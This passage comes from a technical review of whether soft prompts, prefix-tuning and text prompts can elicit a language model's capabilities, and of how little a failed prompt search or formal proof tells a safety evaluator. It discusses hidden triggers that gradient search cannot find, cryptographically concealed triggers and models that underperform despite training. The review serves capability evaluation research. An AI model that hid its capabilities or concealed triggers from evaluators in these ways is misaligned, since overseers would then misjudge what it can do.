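The position of the soft prompt also matters. In most current language models, tokens can attend only to earlier positions. If the soft prompt comes before the question, its vectors at every layer are therefore the same whatever the question is. If it comes after the question, it can attend to the question, so from the second layer on its vectors depend on the question and v in the formula is no longer fixed.

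Petrov and colleagues say that their results need not hold for text prompts or soft prompts placed after the input, and that nobody knows whether such prompts are more powerful. Li and Liang found that trained vectors between the input and the answer did worse than a prefix, but they set those vectors directly inside the network, as in prefix-tuning, so the vectors could not vary with the question. An evaluator who has searched only for prompts placed before the input should therefore also try placing them after it.

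### Whether the attention limit matters in large models

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) accept the analysis for shallow networks but dispute that it explains why prefix-tuning performs poorly on modern language models. They compared attention in the final layer of two such models before and after prefix-tuning, leaving out the prefix positions and rescaling the rest. The attention patterns had changed considerably, but the prefix-tuned models performed badly.

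They also compared the representations in the 18th layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after tuning, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.998 after LoRA. After prefix-tuning it was 0.880 with 16 positions, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64. Prefix-tuning changed the representations more than LoRA did and was also less accurate.

These findings are consistent with the theorem, which allows a prefix to change attention in every layer after the first. They make it less plausible that prefix-tuning fails because attention cannot change. But the evidence is thin, because the attention maps come from one example in each of two datasets, and the similarity scores measure representations, so attention is only inferred. Even a prefix that changes attention a great deal may be unable to produce the pattern a task needs.

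The paper's own explanation is a trade-off that follows from the same formula. If the prefix takes a large share a, the input's contribution is multiplied by 1 − a, and the model responds less to the question's content. With a = 0.9, differences between inputs shrink to a tenth of their size. If the input is long and a is small, the prefix has little effect.

It is hard to tell from these experiments how much either limit matters. On a task about dates, with one training example per class, LLaMA2-7B-Chat reached 21.3% accuracy with prefix-tuning and 67.4% with LoRA. The paper reports a constant learning rate of 0.00002, far below the 0.3 that Lester and colleagues used for soft prompts. The models and methods differ, but part of the gap could be due to the optimizer failing to find a good prefix.

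Yu and colleagues prove that the trade-off exists for text prompts. If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, then for long enough answers the average loss per token is almost the same with the prompt as without it. If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the question hardly affects the model's predictions. For example, suppose four questions have equal length, end in the same token and have four different answers, each longer than its question. With a long enough prompt, the average loss cannot fall noticeably below ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the loss of a model that gives each answer a probability of 1/4 regardless of the question.

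These theorems hold for any fixed transformer of the kind Yu and colleagues define, with any number of layers, but they don't cover soft prompts. Because a vocabulary is finite, the attention that one token can attract is limited, whereas a single large soft vector can attract nearly all of it.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues, whose universality theorem appeared above, also use the attention formula to construct a dataset that no soft prompt of any length can make a one-layer transformer fit. After attention, the layer adds each token's own vector back in and passes the result through a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. The dataset has two examples of two tokens each, both ending in the same token. The proof uses only the output for that last token.

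Suppose the feed-forward block is invertible, so that each target output requires one particular result from the attention step. Call the required results b₁ and b₂, and call the results without a prompt c₁ and c₂. With a prompt, the attention step gives a mixture of the old result and a vector p. This p depends on the prompt and the last token, so it is the same in both examples. The experimenter needs a prompt for which

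b₁ = (a positive number)·c₁ + (a positive number)·p,
b₂ = (a positive number)·c₂ + (a positive number)·p.

The four positive numbers may all be different. Now choose the examples so that the vectors are

- b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and c₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0),
- b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0) and c₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1).

In the first equation, c₁ contributes a positive amount to the third entry and the total must be zero, so the third entry of p must be negative. In the second equation, b₂ and c₂ both have zero in the third entry, so the third entry of p must be zero. No p satisfies both equations, and a longer prompt doesn't help because it only offers more ways to choose p.

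Changing the feed-forward block solves the problem easily, because the attention step gives different results for the two examples and a retrained block can send each to its target. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three datasets built according to the proof, with vectors of ten numbers. Beyond a certain length, adding vectors to the soft prompt no longer reduced the error. Fine-tuning the feed-forward block brought the error almost to zero, and so did LoRA with a rank of only 2.

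This is a certificate for soft prompts of any length and size, and hence for text prompts, but its assumptions are strict. The proof covers one layer without layer normalization, and a prompt counts as a failure if it misses the exact target by any amount. The matrices that the attention step uses must also have full rank, meaning they don't discard any directions. Meyer and colleagues object that this is unrealistic because models usually divide attention among several heads. In BERT-base, for example, each head's value matrix has rank 64 in a space of 768 dimensions.

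Meyer and colleagues prove a version for several heads that keeps only a mild condition on the feed-forward weights, provided the vectors are wide enough for the number of heads. Their result also covers approximate fits. For a large set of targets, every prompt misses at least one target by at least (1 − w)r/2, where r is the length of the shortest target vector and w, which must be below 1, measures the size of the feed-forward weights. If w = 0.5 and the targets have length 10, the miss is at least 2.5. The argument still applies to only one layer.

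### What LoRA needs to memorize the same data

Wang and colleagues also prove bounds on how many trained numbers each method needs to memorize n examples in a one-layer model. For some datasets with n smaller than the vector width d, a soft prompt needs at least n vectors, or n·d numbers. For LoRA, a constant multiple of n·d numbers is always enough if the examples meet the earlier conditions and the feed-forward block has at least n hidden units.

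With 100 examples and vectors of 512 numbers, the soft prompt needs at least 51,200 numbers, and LoRA needs at most some fixed multiple of 51,200. These bounds grow at the same rate, so they don't prove that LoRA needs fewer numbers. But LoRA is guaranteed to succeed at roughly this size, while the soft prompt may need more or, as in the two-example dataset, may never succeed.

For deeper models, Wang and colleagues show that a transformer is invertible, so that different inputs always lead to different outputs, if the attention step and the feed-forward step in every layer are contractions. A contraction always brings two different inputs closer together. When a transformer is invertible, no prompt can fit two questions in a dataset that have exactly the same target output.

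This is because residual connections add a step's input to its result, so each step computes x + f(x). If two different inputs x and x′ led to the same output, f(x) and f(x′) would have to differ by exactly as much as x and x′ do, which is impossible if f is a contraction.

Wang and colleagues check the condition for attention with a bound that grows with the square of the size of the input, including the prompt, so the theorem applies only to prompts below a certain size. The bound also grows with the number of tokens. For a layer with one head and value weights of size 0.5, given 100 tokens and an input of size 10, the weights that produce the attention scores would need a size below about 1/8,000, which is unlikely in a trained model.

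A large prompt can avoid the limit, which may help explain why the soft prompt Wang and colleagues trained on LLaMA-7B kept growing in size until the loss stopped falling.

Requiring exactly equal outputs weakens the result further. A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative can give thousands of reviews the same answer as long as their output vectors all make the same word the most probable. The vectors don't have to be identical, so an invertible network can do this, and the theorem wouldn't rule out the behaviour an evaluator cares about.

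### How many answers a prompt can fix

Meyer and colleagues also prove a theorem about transformers with any number of layers and any weights. It covers masked attention, in which tokens attend only to earlier positions, and allows an approximate fit, but it assumes that all vectors stay below a maximum size r and leaves out layer normalization.

The proof is a counting argument. Within a bounded region of prompts, a transformer has a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast its output can change with the prompt. Prompts that are close enough together therefore give outputs that are indistinguishable at the chosen precision ε. This means a finite number of prompts can represent the whole region, and each one fixes one set of answers. If there are more distinguishable sets of answers than representative prompts, some sets are out of reach of every prompt in the region.

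For example, suppose each number in the prompt has a million settings that make a difference, and each number in an answer has ten distinguishable values. Suppose also that each vector has 512 numbers, as in Pythia-70m, and each answer is one vector. A 64-vector prompt then has 10^(6 × 64 × 512) distinguishable settings, which equals the number of possible sets of answers to 384 questions. With 385 questions, prompts of this length can produce at most one in 10^512 of the possible sets of answers.

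In general, the number of question-and-answer pairs that a prompt can reliably fix grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This bound depends on the constant L only through its logarithm. In the example, L is about 11,000. If L were 10^18, which might be more realistic for a deep network, the number of answers would increase from 384 to about 1,280.

The theorem shows that some answer sets are out of reach, but doesn't identify which. An evaluator wants to know whether a prompt can elicit a particular set, such as the correct answers to 385 chemistry questions, rather than 385 arbitrary answers. If the model learned chemistry in training, that set may well be reachable, perhaps with a three-word instruction. The theorem limits how much new information a prompt can supply, which helps in interpreting a success, as with the dictionary estimates above, but it doesn't make a null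 result on a particular behaviour proof that the behaviour is out of reach.

Meyer and colleagues also prove that lengthening the prompt cannot raise the number of pairs indefinitely. Attention computes weighted averages, so its output depends on the proportion of each kind of vector in the context. Repeating every vector a thousand times does not change these proportions. Once prompts are very long, almost any longer prompt resembles one that is already available, so the number of distinguishable prompts stops growing. The limit on the number of pairs depends on the model's weights, the maximum vector size and the precision.

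The paper presents this as the first formal proof of why models get worse with long contexts, but the ceiling looks far too high to explain that. The theorem takes effect at roughly (2Lr)^d pairs, times a smaller factor. With 512-number vectors and an Lr of only 5, that comes to 10^512 pairs, which is more than any dataset will ever contain.

These counting arguments also don't distinguish prompts from weight changes. A LoRA update with a fixed number of parameters at a fixed precision also has finitely many settings, so it can determine only a limited number of arbitrary answers.

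### Prompts as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) starts from training instead of attention. A network that learns to predict sequences from many tasks has to infer the task from the beginning of each sequence. The best possible predictor does this by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each task, based on how often the task occurred in training, and updates these probabilities with every token. With enough capacity and training, a network approaches this predictor.

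On this view, a text prompt is evidence about the task. Genewein and colleagues call prompting optimal when the prompted predictor does about as well on the target as a predictor built for it. This is possible when the target is a single task with a positive prior probability, because a long enough sequence of typical tokens makes that task all but certain. They identify two kinds of target for which prompting may not be optimal.

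One is a mixture of tasks. Suppose a predictor was trained on flips of coins whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The target is a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%. The ideal predictor for this bag starts at 0.5. After one head, there is an 80% chance that the coin is the second kind, so the ideal predictor gives another head a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

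The prompted predictor starts at 0.5 only if the prompt contains equal numbers of heads and tails, say m of each. After one more head, it gives heads a probability of (m + 2)/(2m + 3). This is 2/3 for an empty prompt and falls as m grows, so it never reaches 0.68. No prompt can match this target because every prompt concentrates the predictor's belief around one value, and the target requires belief concentrated around two.

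A suitable prompt can still preserve both possibilities if the training coins came in two kinds, or if values in the middle were missing. Genewein and colleagues also show that an idealized predictor covering all computable tasks can be prompted towards any of them, though the prompts may be extremely long. A language model trained on many descriptions of mixed tasks may be closer to these exceptions than to the simple coin predictor.

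The other kind of target is a substantially new task, which requires behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture. Such a task has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so no prompt can raise it. A coin with an unfamiliar bias doesn't count as new if similar biases occurred in training. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what would count as new for the largest models, because nobody can write down their training mixture.

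The novelty case matters more to an evaluator, because someone who wants help with a dangerous task usually wants help with that one task, not an ideal prediction for a mixture. But the novelty argument only helps if the evaluator already knows that training contained nothing the model could use to assemble the behaviour.

The theory also covers only text prompts. A soft vector outside the vocabulary isn't evidence about any task, and it can put the network into a state that no text would produce. Genewein and colleagues say the limits of this are unclear. In their coin-flip experiments, soft prompts did better than the best text prompt of the same length but could not match the ideal predictor for the two-coin mixture. Some forms of weight tuning could match it.

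### Why these proofs give an evaluator little assurance

The theorems differ in which of the three claims they support: that no text prompt produces a behaviour, that no soft prompt does, or that no small weight change does.

| Result | Layers covered | Kind of fit | Limit on vector size | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, attention ratios | the first | exact | none | new attention ratios, for every soft prompt before the input |
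| Wang and colleagues, two examples | one | exact | none | one constructed dataset, for every soft prompt |
| Meyer and colleagues, several heads | one | approximate | none | many constructed datasets, for every soft prompt |
| Wang and colleagues, invertible models | any number | exact | yes | identical outputs for different inputs, for small enough soft prompts |
| Meyer and colleagues, counting | any number | approximate | yes | most large sets of arbitrary answers, for soft prompts of a given length |
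| Yu and colleagues, short and long prompts | any number | loss threshold | text only | low loss on certain tasks, for very short or very long text prompts |
| Genewein and colleagues, Bayesian limits | idealized predictor | near-optimal | text only | some mixtures and all substantially new tasks, for text prompts |

None of these proofs supports the claim about weights, and none shows that no soft prompt can elicit a particular useful skill from a trained model with many layers. The firmest results concern one layer. Those that cover deep models either assume conditions that real models probably violate or don't identify the behaviours they exclude.

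Petrov and colleagues nevertheless suggest using prefix-tuning to find out what a model can do. If prefix-tuning fails on a task, they write, the model "likely lacks one of the key" skills for it. That inference holds only if the search found the best available prefix. It also depends on what "lacks" means. A network may need only a sign flip in one matrix to reverse its attention pattern. It lacks the reversed pattern in the sense that no prefix can produce it in that layer, but anyone who can edit the weights could add it almost immediately.

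The gap between prompts and weights therefore limits what an evaluator can conclude from such a proof. If a company offers a model only through a text interface, the people it worries about can use only text, and a proof about soft prompts would cover more than they can do. If it publishes the weights, sells fine-tuning as a service or loses the weights to a thief, those people can also retrain the model, which is their strongest method and one the proof doesn't cover. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a rank-2 update to the weights was enough to fit examples that no prompt of any length can fit.

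## Why a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists

Without a proof for a real model, an evaluator has to search for prompts, and a failed search shows only that none of the prompts it tried worked. A gradient descent run of 30,000 steps tries roughly 30,000 soft prompts, out of infinitely many of the same length.

### How gradient descent can miss a prompt that works

A search can miss a working prompt even when the prompt is a single number, x. Suppose the loss is (x² − 1)² + 0.2x + 0.5, and the target is a loss of 0.5 or less. The loss has one valley at x ≈ −1.02, where it falls to 0.30 and meets the target, and another at x ≈ 0.97, where it only falls to 0.70. A search that starts anywhere above x ≈ 0.05 and takes small steps moves to the bottom of the shallower valley and stays there, because it is a local minimum, where every small step raises the loss. A prompt with 32,768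 numbers has many more directions in which the loss might fall, so local minima that miss the target may be less common, but nothing guarantees that there are none.

A gradient-based search can also fail where the loss is almost flat. Suppose a behaviour requires an attention head to attend to one particular prompt vector, whose score is 20 below that of a competing vector. The required vector then gets a share a of the attention equal to about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths. As its score rises, this share grows at a rate of a(1 − a), which is also about two billionths. Raising the score by 25 would give the vector 99% of the attention, but the gradient is too small to indicate this. Some optimizers enlarge small gradients, which only helps if the gradients from other parts of the loss aren't much larger.

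The starting point therefore matters, and it is hard to know in advance which one is best. *Concentrate Attention* (2024) compared five starting points for an ordinary soft prompt. Accuracy on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, ranged from 62.0% to 67.3%. Starting from words in the task's own data worked best, and starting from random vocabulary words worked worst. The order was reversed on a second task, QNLI, but all the scores were close to 50%, so the differences may be noise. The prompts were also trained on different data from the data they were tested on, so part of the spread may reflect how well they transferred rather than how well they were optimized.

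*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that, in vision-language models, starting the search from the embedding of a single space worked best on five of eight datasets, while starting points rich in meaning were the least reliable. Because results depend so much on the starting point, *MetaPrompting* (2022) trains it on other tasks.

*Residual Prompt Tuning* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that ordinary searches miss better prompts. It passes the prompt vectors through a small trainable network during the search, which changes the path that gradient descent takes. The result is still a sequence of input vectors for a frozen model. These prompts did significantly better than ordinary soft prompts on SuperGLUE with three models, so better prompts existed that the ordinary search had not found. With 100 vectors on T5-Large, even the improved search scored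 7.8 points below fine-tuning, and nobody knows how much of that gap a still better search would close.

### Can a trainable model hide from gradients?

Nordby argues more optimistically that because gradient descent trained the model, the model must be transparent to gradient descent, and therefore "a differentiable model cannot hide features of its implementation from soft prompts". This is partly right, because backpropagation differentiates the computation that the network actually performs, so the gradient cannot be false. But a gradient only describes how the loss responds to tiny changes in the current prompt. It may contain no information about a very different prompt that works.

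Training and prompt search also use different gradients. For example, a unit inside a network might compute max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9) and cause some behaviour when its output is 1. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is 1 only when all ten inputs are 1. Training examples that contain this trigger make the unit active. The gradient for each weight is then the error signal multiplied by an input of 1, so training can easily adjust the weights.

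An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger might start with all ten inputs at 0. The sum is −9, so the output is 0 and stays at 0 if the inputs change slightly. The gradient for every input is therefore exactly zero, even though the weights were easy to train. Real models have smoother units and many parallel paths, so their gradients would rarely be exactly zero, but they can still be tiny or point towards something other than the trigger.

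Nordby's argument is stronger for a model that predicts ordinary text worse than it could, because training rewards accurate prediction and should have removed any tendency to underperform. Nordby concedes that if a model could resist the training gradients, soft prompts trained in the same way might fail too. But a capability that appears only after an unusual prompt doesn't worsen the model's predictions on ordinary text, so training creates no pressure to expose it. Someone can even use cryptography to hide a trigger so that, under standard assumptions, no efficient search will find it.

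Nordby's claim is therefore too strong. Gradients make a search much more powerful than trial and error, but they don't guarantee that it will find a working prompt when one exists. Nordby's own list of limitations supports this, since it includes unstable runs and prompts that were still improving when training stopped.

### Deciding whether a text prompt exists is NP-complete

Yu and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can determine in every case whether a suitable text prompt exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Replacing gradient descent with a better algorithm is therefore unlikely to settle every case efficiently. The inputs to their problem are a transformer, a set of questions and answers, a loss threshold, and a maximum prompt length that is polynomial in the length of the answers. Deciding whether a prompt within that length meets the loss threshold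 is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This holds even for a single question and answer, and also if the model always outputs its most probable token.

Yu and colleagues' proof turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into transformers. Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of N variables satisfies all M clauses, such as "A or B or not C". The transformer has one token for each variable and one for each clause.

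1. An attention layer averages over the input, which reveals what share of it each variable's token takes up. A share of at least 1/N counts as true, and a share close to zero counts as false.
2. The correct answer lists the clause tokens in order. The weights make each next step of the answer probable only if the prompt's choice of true and false satisfies the corresponding clause.
3. The loss threshold is ln 2, so the whole answer must have a probability of at least 1/2. One unsatisfied clause is enough to prevent this.

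If the puzzle has a solution in which only variables 2 and 5 are true, a working prompt repeats 3M times the token for variable 2, then repeats 3M times the token for variable 5. Anyone who could always tell whether a working prompt exists could therefore solve the puzzles, after separately checking the all-true and all-false cases.

The weights in this proof encode a puzzle, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such weights. Computer programs also solve many large 3-SAT puzzles that arise in practice, although they fail on some puzzles. The theorem therefore doesn't show that finding a prompt for any particular trained model is hard. Yu and colleagues add that the theorem applies to the best possible prompt, not to the local optima that gradient methods usually reach.

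The theorem is more informative about proofs that no prompt works. Showing that a model cannot be prompted into a dangerous behaviour requires such a proof. Anyone can verify that a given prompt works by running the model, but there is in general no comparably short proof that no prompt works, unless NP = coNP, which is also widely doubted. For a specific model and prompt length, one could in principle try every text prompt, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²⁸⁸ prompts of 64 tokens.

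### Similar results for continuous inputs

There seems to be no equivalent theorem for soft prompts. The closest results concern simpler systems with continuous inputs. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) covers the problem of deciding whether any input from a specified set leads to an output in another specified set, for networks without attention. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and a single output number. Transformers contain blocks of this kind, so searching for a soft prompt is probably no easier in the worst case.

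*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, in which a position called the query attends to positions called the keys. If each number in the query and in a key can vary within its own interval, deciding whether the head's output can reach a given value is NP-hard, even with only two tokens. Once the attention scores can move by a constant amount, no efficient algorithm can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its range, unless P = NP.

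However, Ataei shows how to compute the exact worst case efficiently when the query is fixed. A soft prompt placed before a question leaves the question's own vectors unchanged in the first layer, so for a single question, the method applies to any first-layer head whose query comes from one of the question's tokens. It no longer applies from the second layer on, because the prompt has by then changed the queries too.

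### From the tested questions to new ones

Even a proof that no prompt works on the test questions would leave open whether one works on others. Yu and colleagues give a bound for text prompts. Let T be the size of the vocabulary, L the maximum prompt length and N the number of randomly drawn examples. A prompt solves an example if the loss is below a chosen threshold. With probability 1 − δ, the share of examples that a prompt solves in the sample differs from its share in the whole population by at most

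(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N,

for every prompt of length L or less at once.

For 64-token prompts and a vocabulary of 32,000, reducing this difference to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 550,000 examples. Proving that no such prompt solves more than 20% of the sample would then show, with the same confidence, that none solves more than 30% of the population. A failed search doesn't prove this about the sample, because it may have missed the best prompt.

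Yu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, the required number of examples grows in proportion to prompt length. For some transformer and some population of questions, a prompt of 42 tokens can fit a sample of 100 examples and fail on almost all the other questions.

The bound depends on the number of possible prompts, so it doesn't apply directly to soft prompts, whose vectors can vary continuously. If each number is stored in 16 bits, a 64-vector soft prompt for Pythia-70m has a finite number of settings, but the same argument would require about 290 million examples. Soft prompts often generalize from far fewer, and this worst-case bound can't explain why.

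### What a certificate would need

Certifying that no soft prompt succeeds requires showing that the task loss stays above the success threshold for every prompt of a stated length, position and maximum size. The simplest way to extend results from tested prompts to untested ones is to use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change as the prompt changes.

Suppose a prompt has a loss of 2.0, the target loss is 0.5, and the loss can fall by at most 100 per unit of distance. The loss must fall by 1.5 to reach the target, so every successful prompt is at least 1.5/100 = 0.015 away. One evaluation therefore rules out every prompt closer than 0.015 to the one tested.

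If a soft prompt is one vector of 512 numbers with a maximum length of 1, the possible prompts form a ball of radius 1. A ball of radius 0.015 takes up only 0.015⁵¹² of that volume. Even if every tested prompt had a loss of 2.0, covering the larger ball with balls of radius 0.015 would take at least (1/0.015)⁵¹² tested prompts, which is more than 10⁹³³.

Because the space has so many dimensions, a smaller constant makes covering it point by point practical only if one point almost suffices. With a constant of 1.5, a single evaluation at the centre would rule out the whole ball. With a constant of 2, the evaluator would need more than 10⁶³ evaluations. A million evaluations could be enough only if the constant were below about 1.54.

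Real constants are probably much larger. Meyer and colleagues note that attention has no Lipschitz constant if the input vectors can be arbitrarily large. For 100 tokens of size 1 and weight matrices of size 1, the bound they cite for one attention head is about 39. For tokens of size 10, it is about 3,500. Bounds for successive layers multiply, so six layers with a bound of 39 each would have a combined bound of more than 3 billion. The true constant may be much smaller, but a certificate can only use a proven bound.

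### How far formal verification has come

Formal verification follows a whole set of inputs through the network at once and computes limits that the outputs cannot exceed. If the limits exclude the unwanted output, this proves that no input in the set can produce it. If they don't, the output may still be impossible, because the limits become looser with each operation.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, say that transformer verification is at "a very early stage". They tested their method on ten models, which were small classifiers and TinyBERT, a compact language model. They checked whether moving some word embeddings slightly could change a model's judgement of a text as positive or negative. A soft prompt can be far from any word's embedding, so a certificate that no soft prompt works would have to cover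 a much larger region.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, tested their certification method on small image classifiers. On a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, it certified 77.8% of correctly classified images when each pixel could change by up to 0.03, compared with 20.3% for a standard method. When the limit was 0.05, their method certified 26.0%. On a model that recognizes all ten digits, it certified only 1.2% at 0.03. In an artificial test with attention over 32 or more tokens, it certified nothing. They report that exact methods do not scale to ordinary attention.

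Ataei's method has produced bounds for GPT-2 small, an older language model, but only for one attention head at a time. The bounds cover all 144 heads and allow every token vector in a head's input to move by a small fraction of its length. When that fraction was 0.2%, every bound was within 10% of the range over which the head's output could move. At 2%, only 24% of the bounds were that accurate. With 13 tokens, a single bound took a median of more than six minutes to compute.

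For comparison, replacing a vector with one of equal length at a right angle to it is a change of 141% of its length. Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work. These methods therefore seem far from producing a certificate for a 64-vector soft prompt, even in the smallest Pythia model.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

If we can't prove that no prompt causes an unwanted output, we could try to estimate how likely the output is without finding a prompt that causes it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often a chosen token is the model's top prediction on inputs drawn from a specified distribution. If that probability is one in a billion, random sampling would need about a billion inputs to find one case.

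Importance sampling is meant to save effort by searching for inputs that cause the output and then correcting for how unlikely they are. But this search is at least as hard as the original one, and if it finds nothing, the estimate will probably be zero. The paper therefore proposes fitting a simple distribution to the model's internal activations and using it to calculate the probability. Its method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million artificial activations. The estimate can be positive even if none of the 1,000 inputs caused the output.

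The method treats the two parts as independent, and Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Their method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. If an activation has a one in ten chance of passing each of nine successive thresholds, the overall probability is one in a billion. On models with one, two and four layers and probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, their method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

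These methods are useful because they don't need a working prompt, but they estimate how often random inputs cause an output, whereas an attacker chooses the input. If only one 64-token text prompt works, a random prompt has about a 10⁻²⁸⁸ chance of matching it, far below the range of probabilities in these tests. The fitted distribution may also include activations that no input can produce, so a positive estimate doesn't prove that a working prompt exists.

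### What repeated failures can bound

An evaluator can still learn something from repeating the search. Suppose each run starts from an independently drawn random prompt and succeeds with an unknown probability p. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is about 14% for 20 failed runs and about 1% for 300. It is 63% for three runs, the number Lester and colleagues used for each T5 model.

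The limit applies to one procedure, with its particular starting distribution, training data, learning rate and number of steps. With a different learning rate, the success rate could be much higher. The limit is also less reassuring when runs are easy to repeat. A success rate of 0.9% is compatible with 300 failures, but at that rate, someone who ran the same search 1,000 times would have a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

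A success rate of zero also does not mean that no prompt exists. In the example with one number, suppose every run starts between 0.5 and 1.5 and takes small steps. Every run then ends at a loss of 0.70, no matter how often the evaluator repeats the search, even though a prompt at −1.02 has a loss of 0.30.

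## Experiments on small networks whose training is fully known

When a soft prompt search fails on a large language model, it is hard to check whether the model had the skill, because its training data cover so much. Researchers who train a small network from scratch know which tasks they trained it on. If the tasks are simple enough, they can also calculate the best possible score and see how far a prompt's score falls below it.

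### Sorting digits in a new order

Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits, each between 0 and 7, in ascending order. It got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Averaged over ten random seeds, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and a prefix with one position reached 0%.

The attention patterns show what went wrong. When producing the first digit, the original model attended mainly to the smallest digits in the input, while the fine-tuned model attended to the largest. With the prefix, the original model still attended to the smallest digits, as the theorem on attention ratios predicts for a one-layer model.

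Both methods reduced the model's rate of sorting in ascending order to 0%. Removing the prefix restores the old skill, whereas fine-tuning has overwritten it.

### Selecting one of four trained tasks

Petrov and colleagues then trained a one-layer model with four attention heads on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2 to every digit. Each training example showed the solution to one of these tasks, chosen at random, and nothing in the input indicated which. The model therefore had to guess, and it scored between 22% and 25% on each task.

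A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% (sorting down) and 98% (adding 2). The prefix could not elicit sorting down from the first model, but it was easy to elicit from this one because this model had been trained on it. One of the model's heads attended to the largest digits first, another to the smallest first, and the other two to the digits in order.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer computes all four answers at once and stores them in different directions of the same vector. The feed-forward block then selects one, and the prefix influences the selection by shifting the vector in a fixed direction. To check this, they plotted activations from ten inputs at the position where the model selects a task. Without a prefix, the activations didn't predict which task the model would perform. With prefixes, they formed a separate cluster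 for each task.

### A new combination and a new skill

Petrov and colleagues also tested two tasks that were not in the training data. They trained a deeper model, which the paper describes as having 40 layers, on the same four tasks and gave it prefixes with ten positions.

One new task was to sort the digits in ascending order and then add 1 to each. The model had practised both steps but never together, and with a prefix it reached 93%. The other task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so that 2, 6, 0, 1, 4, 6, 3, 0, 1, 2 becomes 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2. The best prefix scored 1% on this task, even though a transformer needs only two layers with two heads to solve it exactly.

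The failure on counting is more informative than most null results because Petrov and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the four tasks the model had been trained to do, and prefixes of the same length reached 100% on each. The search can therefore find working prefixes, although counting might need a more precisely tuned one than the other tasks.

### LoRA and a prefix with equal numbers of parameters

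A prefix might fail at counting because it has too few trainable parameters. To test this, Petrov and colleagues trained a model with four layers and four heads on the same four tasks. They then tried to teach it to count with either a rank-1 LoRA update, applied only to the feed-forward blocks, or a 12-position prefix with exactly as many trainable parameters. LoRA reached 92% and the prefix scored 0%.

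A rank-1 LoRA update to a weight matrix adds b(a·x) to the output for an input x, where a and b are trained vectors. Like a one-position prefix, it adds a fixed direction in an amount that depends on the input, but LoRA's amount can be negative. If a = (1, −1), the outputs for the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) move by 2b and −2b, so the update pushes them apart. A one-position prefix can only pull the outputs of its layer towards one vector.

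Petrov and colleagues attribute the prefix's failure to counting requiring new attention patterns. However, the LoRA update reached 92% without changing the attention matrices. If counting does require new patterns, the frozen matrices could produce them once their input vectors changed. A prefix also changes the vectors that later layers receive, so either it can't change them in the way counting requires, or the search didn't find a prefix that does.

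The comparison was designed to equalize parameter counts, so it doesn't show what the best prefix of any length could do. Li and Liang found that lengthening the prefix improved performance up to about 200 positions for summarizing articles, but only up to about ten for describing tables in words. Twelve positions is more than the ten digits in each question, but it may not be enough for counting.

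### Does a failed prefix mean that the model lacks a skill?

Petrov and colleagues claim that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a key skill for it, and these experiments are the main empirical support for that claim. The claim held in all of them. Prefixes succeeded on the tasks the models had been trained on and on a combination of those tasks, and failed on tasks that needed something new. This is reasonable evidence about what a prefix can bring out of a small frozen model.

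However, none of these models was built to have a skill that the search would miss, which is the case that worries an evaluator most. In the four-task model, each skill appeared in about a quarter of the answers without a prefix, so the prefix only had to make a common behaviour more common. A skill that the model almost never shows could be much harder to find. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how often an evaluator using the rule would wrongly conclude that a skill is missing.

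The word "lacks" remains ambiguous even when the training tasks are known. To sort the sequence above, a model has to write 0 twice and 4 once, so it must keep track of how many times each digit appears. The model may therefore already do something close to counting. If so, the LoRA update may only have had to make this information available in a different form, which could explain why such a small change was enough.

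Suppose counting were a dangerous capability and an evaluator tested the four-layer model with a 12-position prefix. The evaluator would report 0%, which is correct for this search. But that result gives no protection against anyone with the weights and suitable training examples, who could reach 92% by training the same number of parameters.

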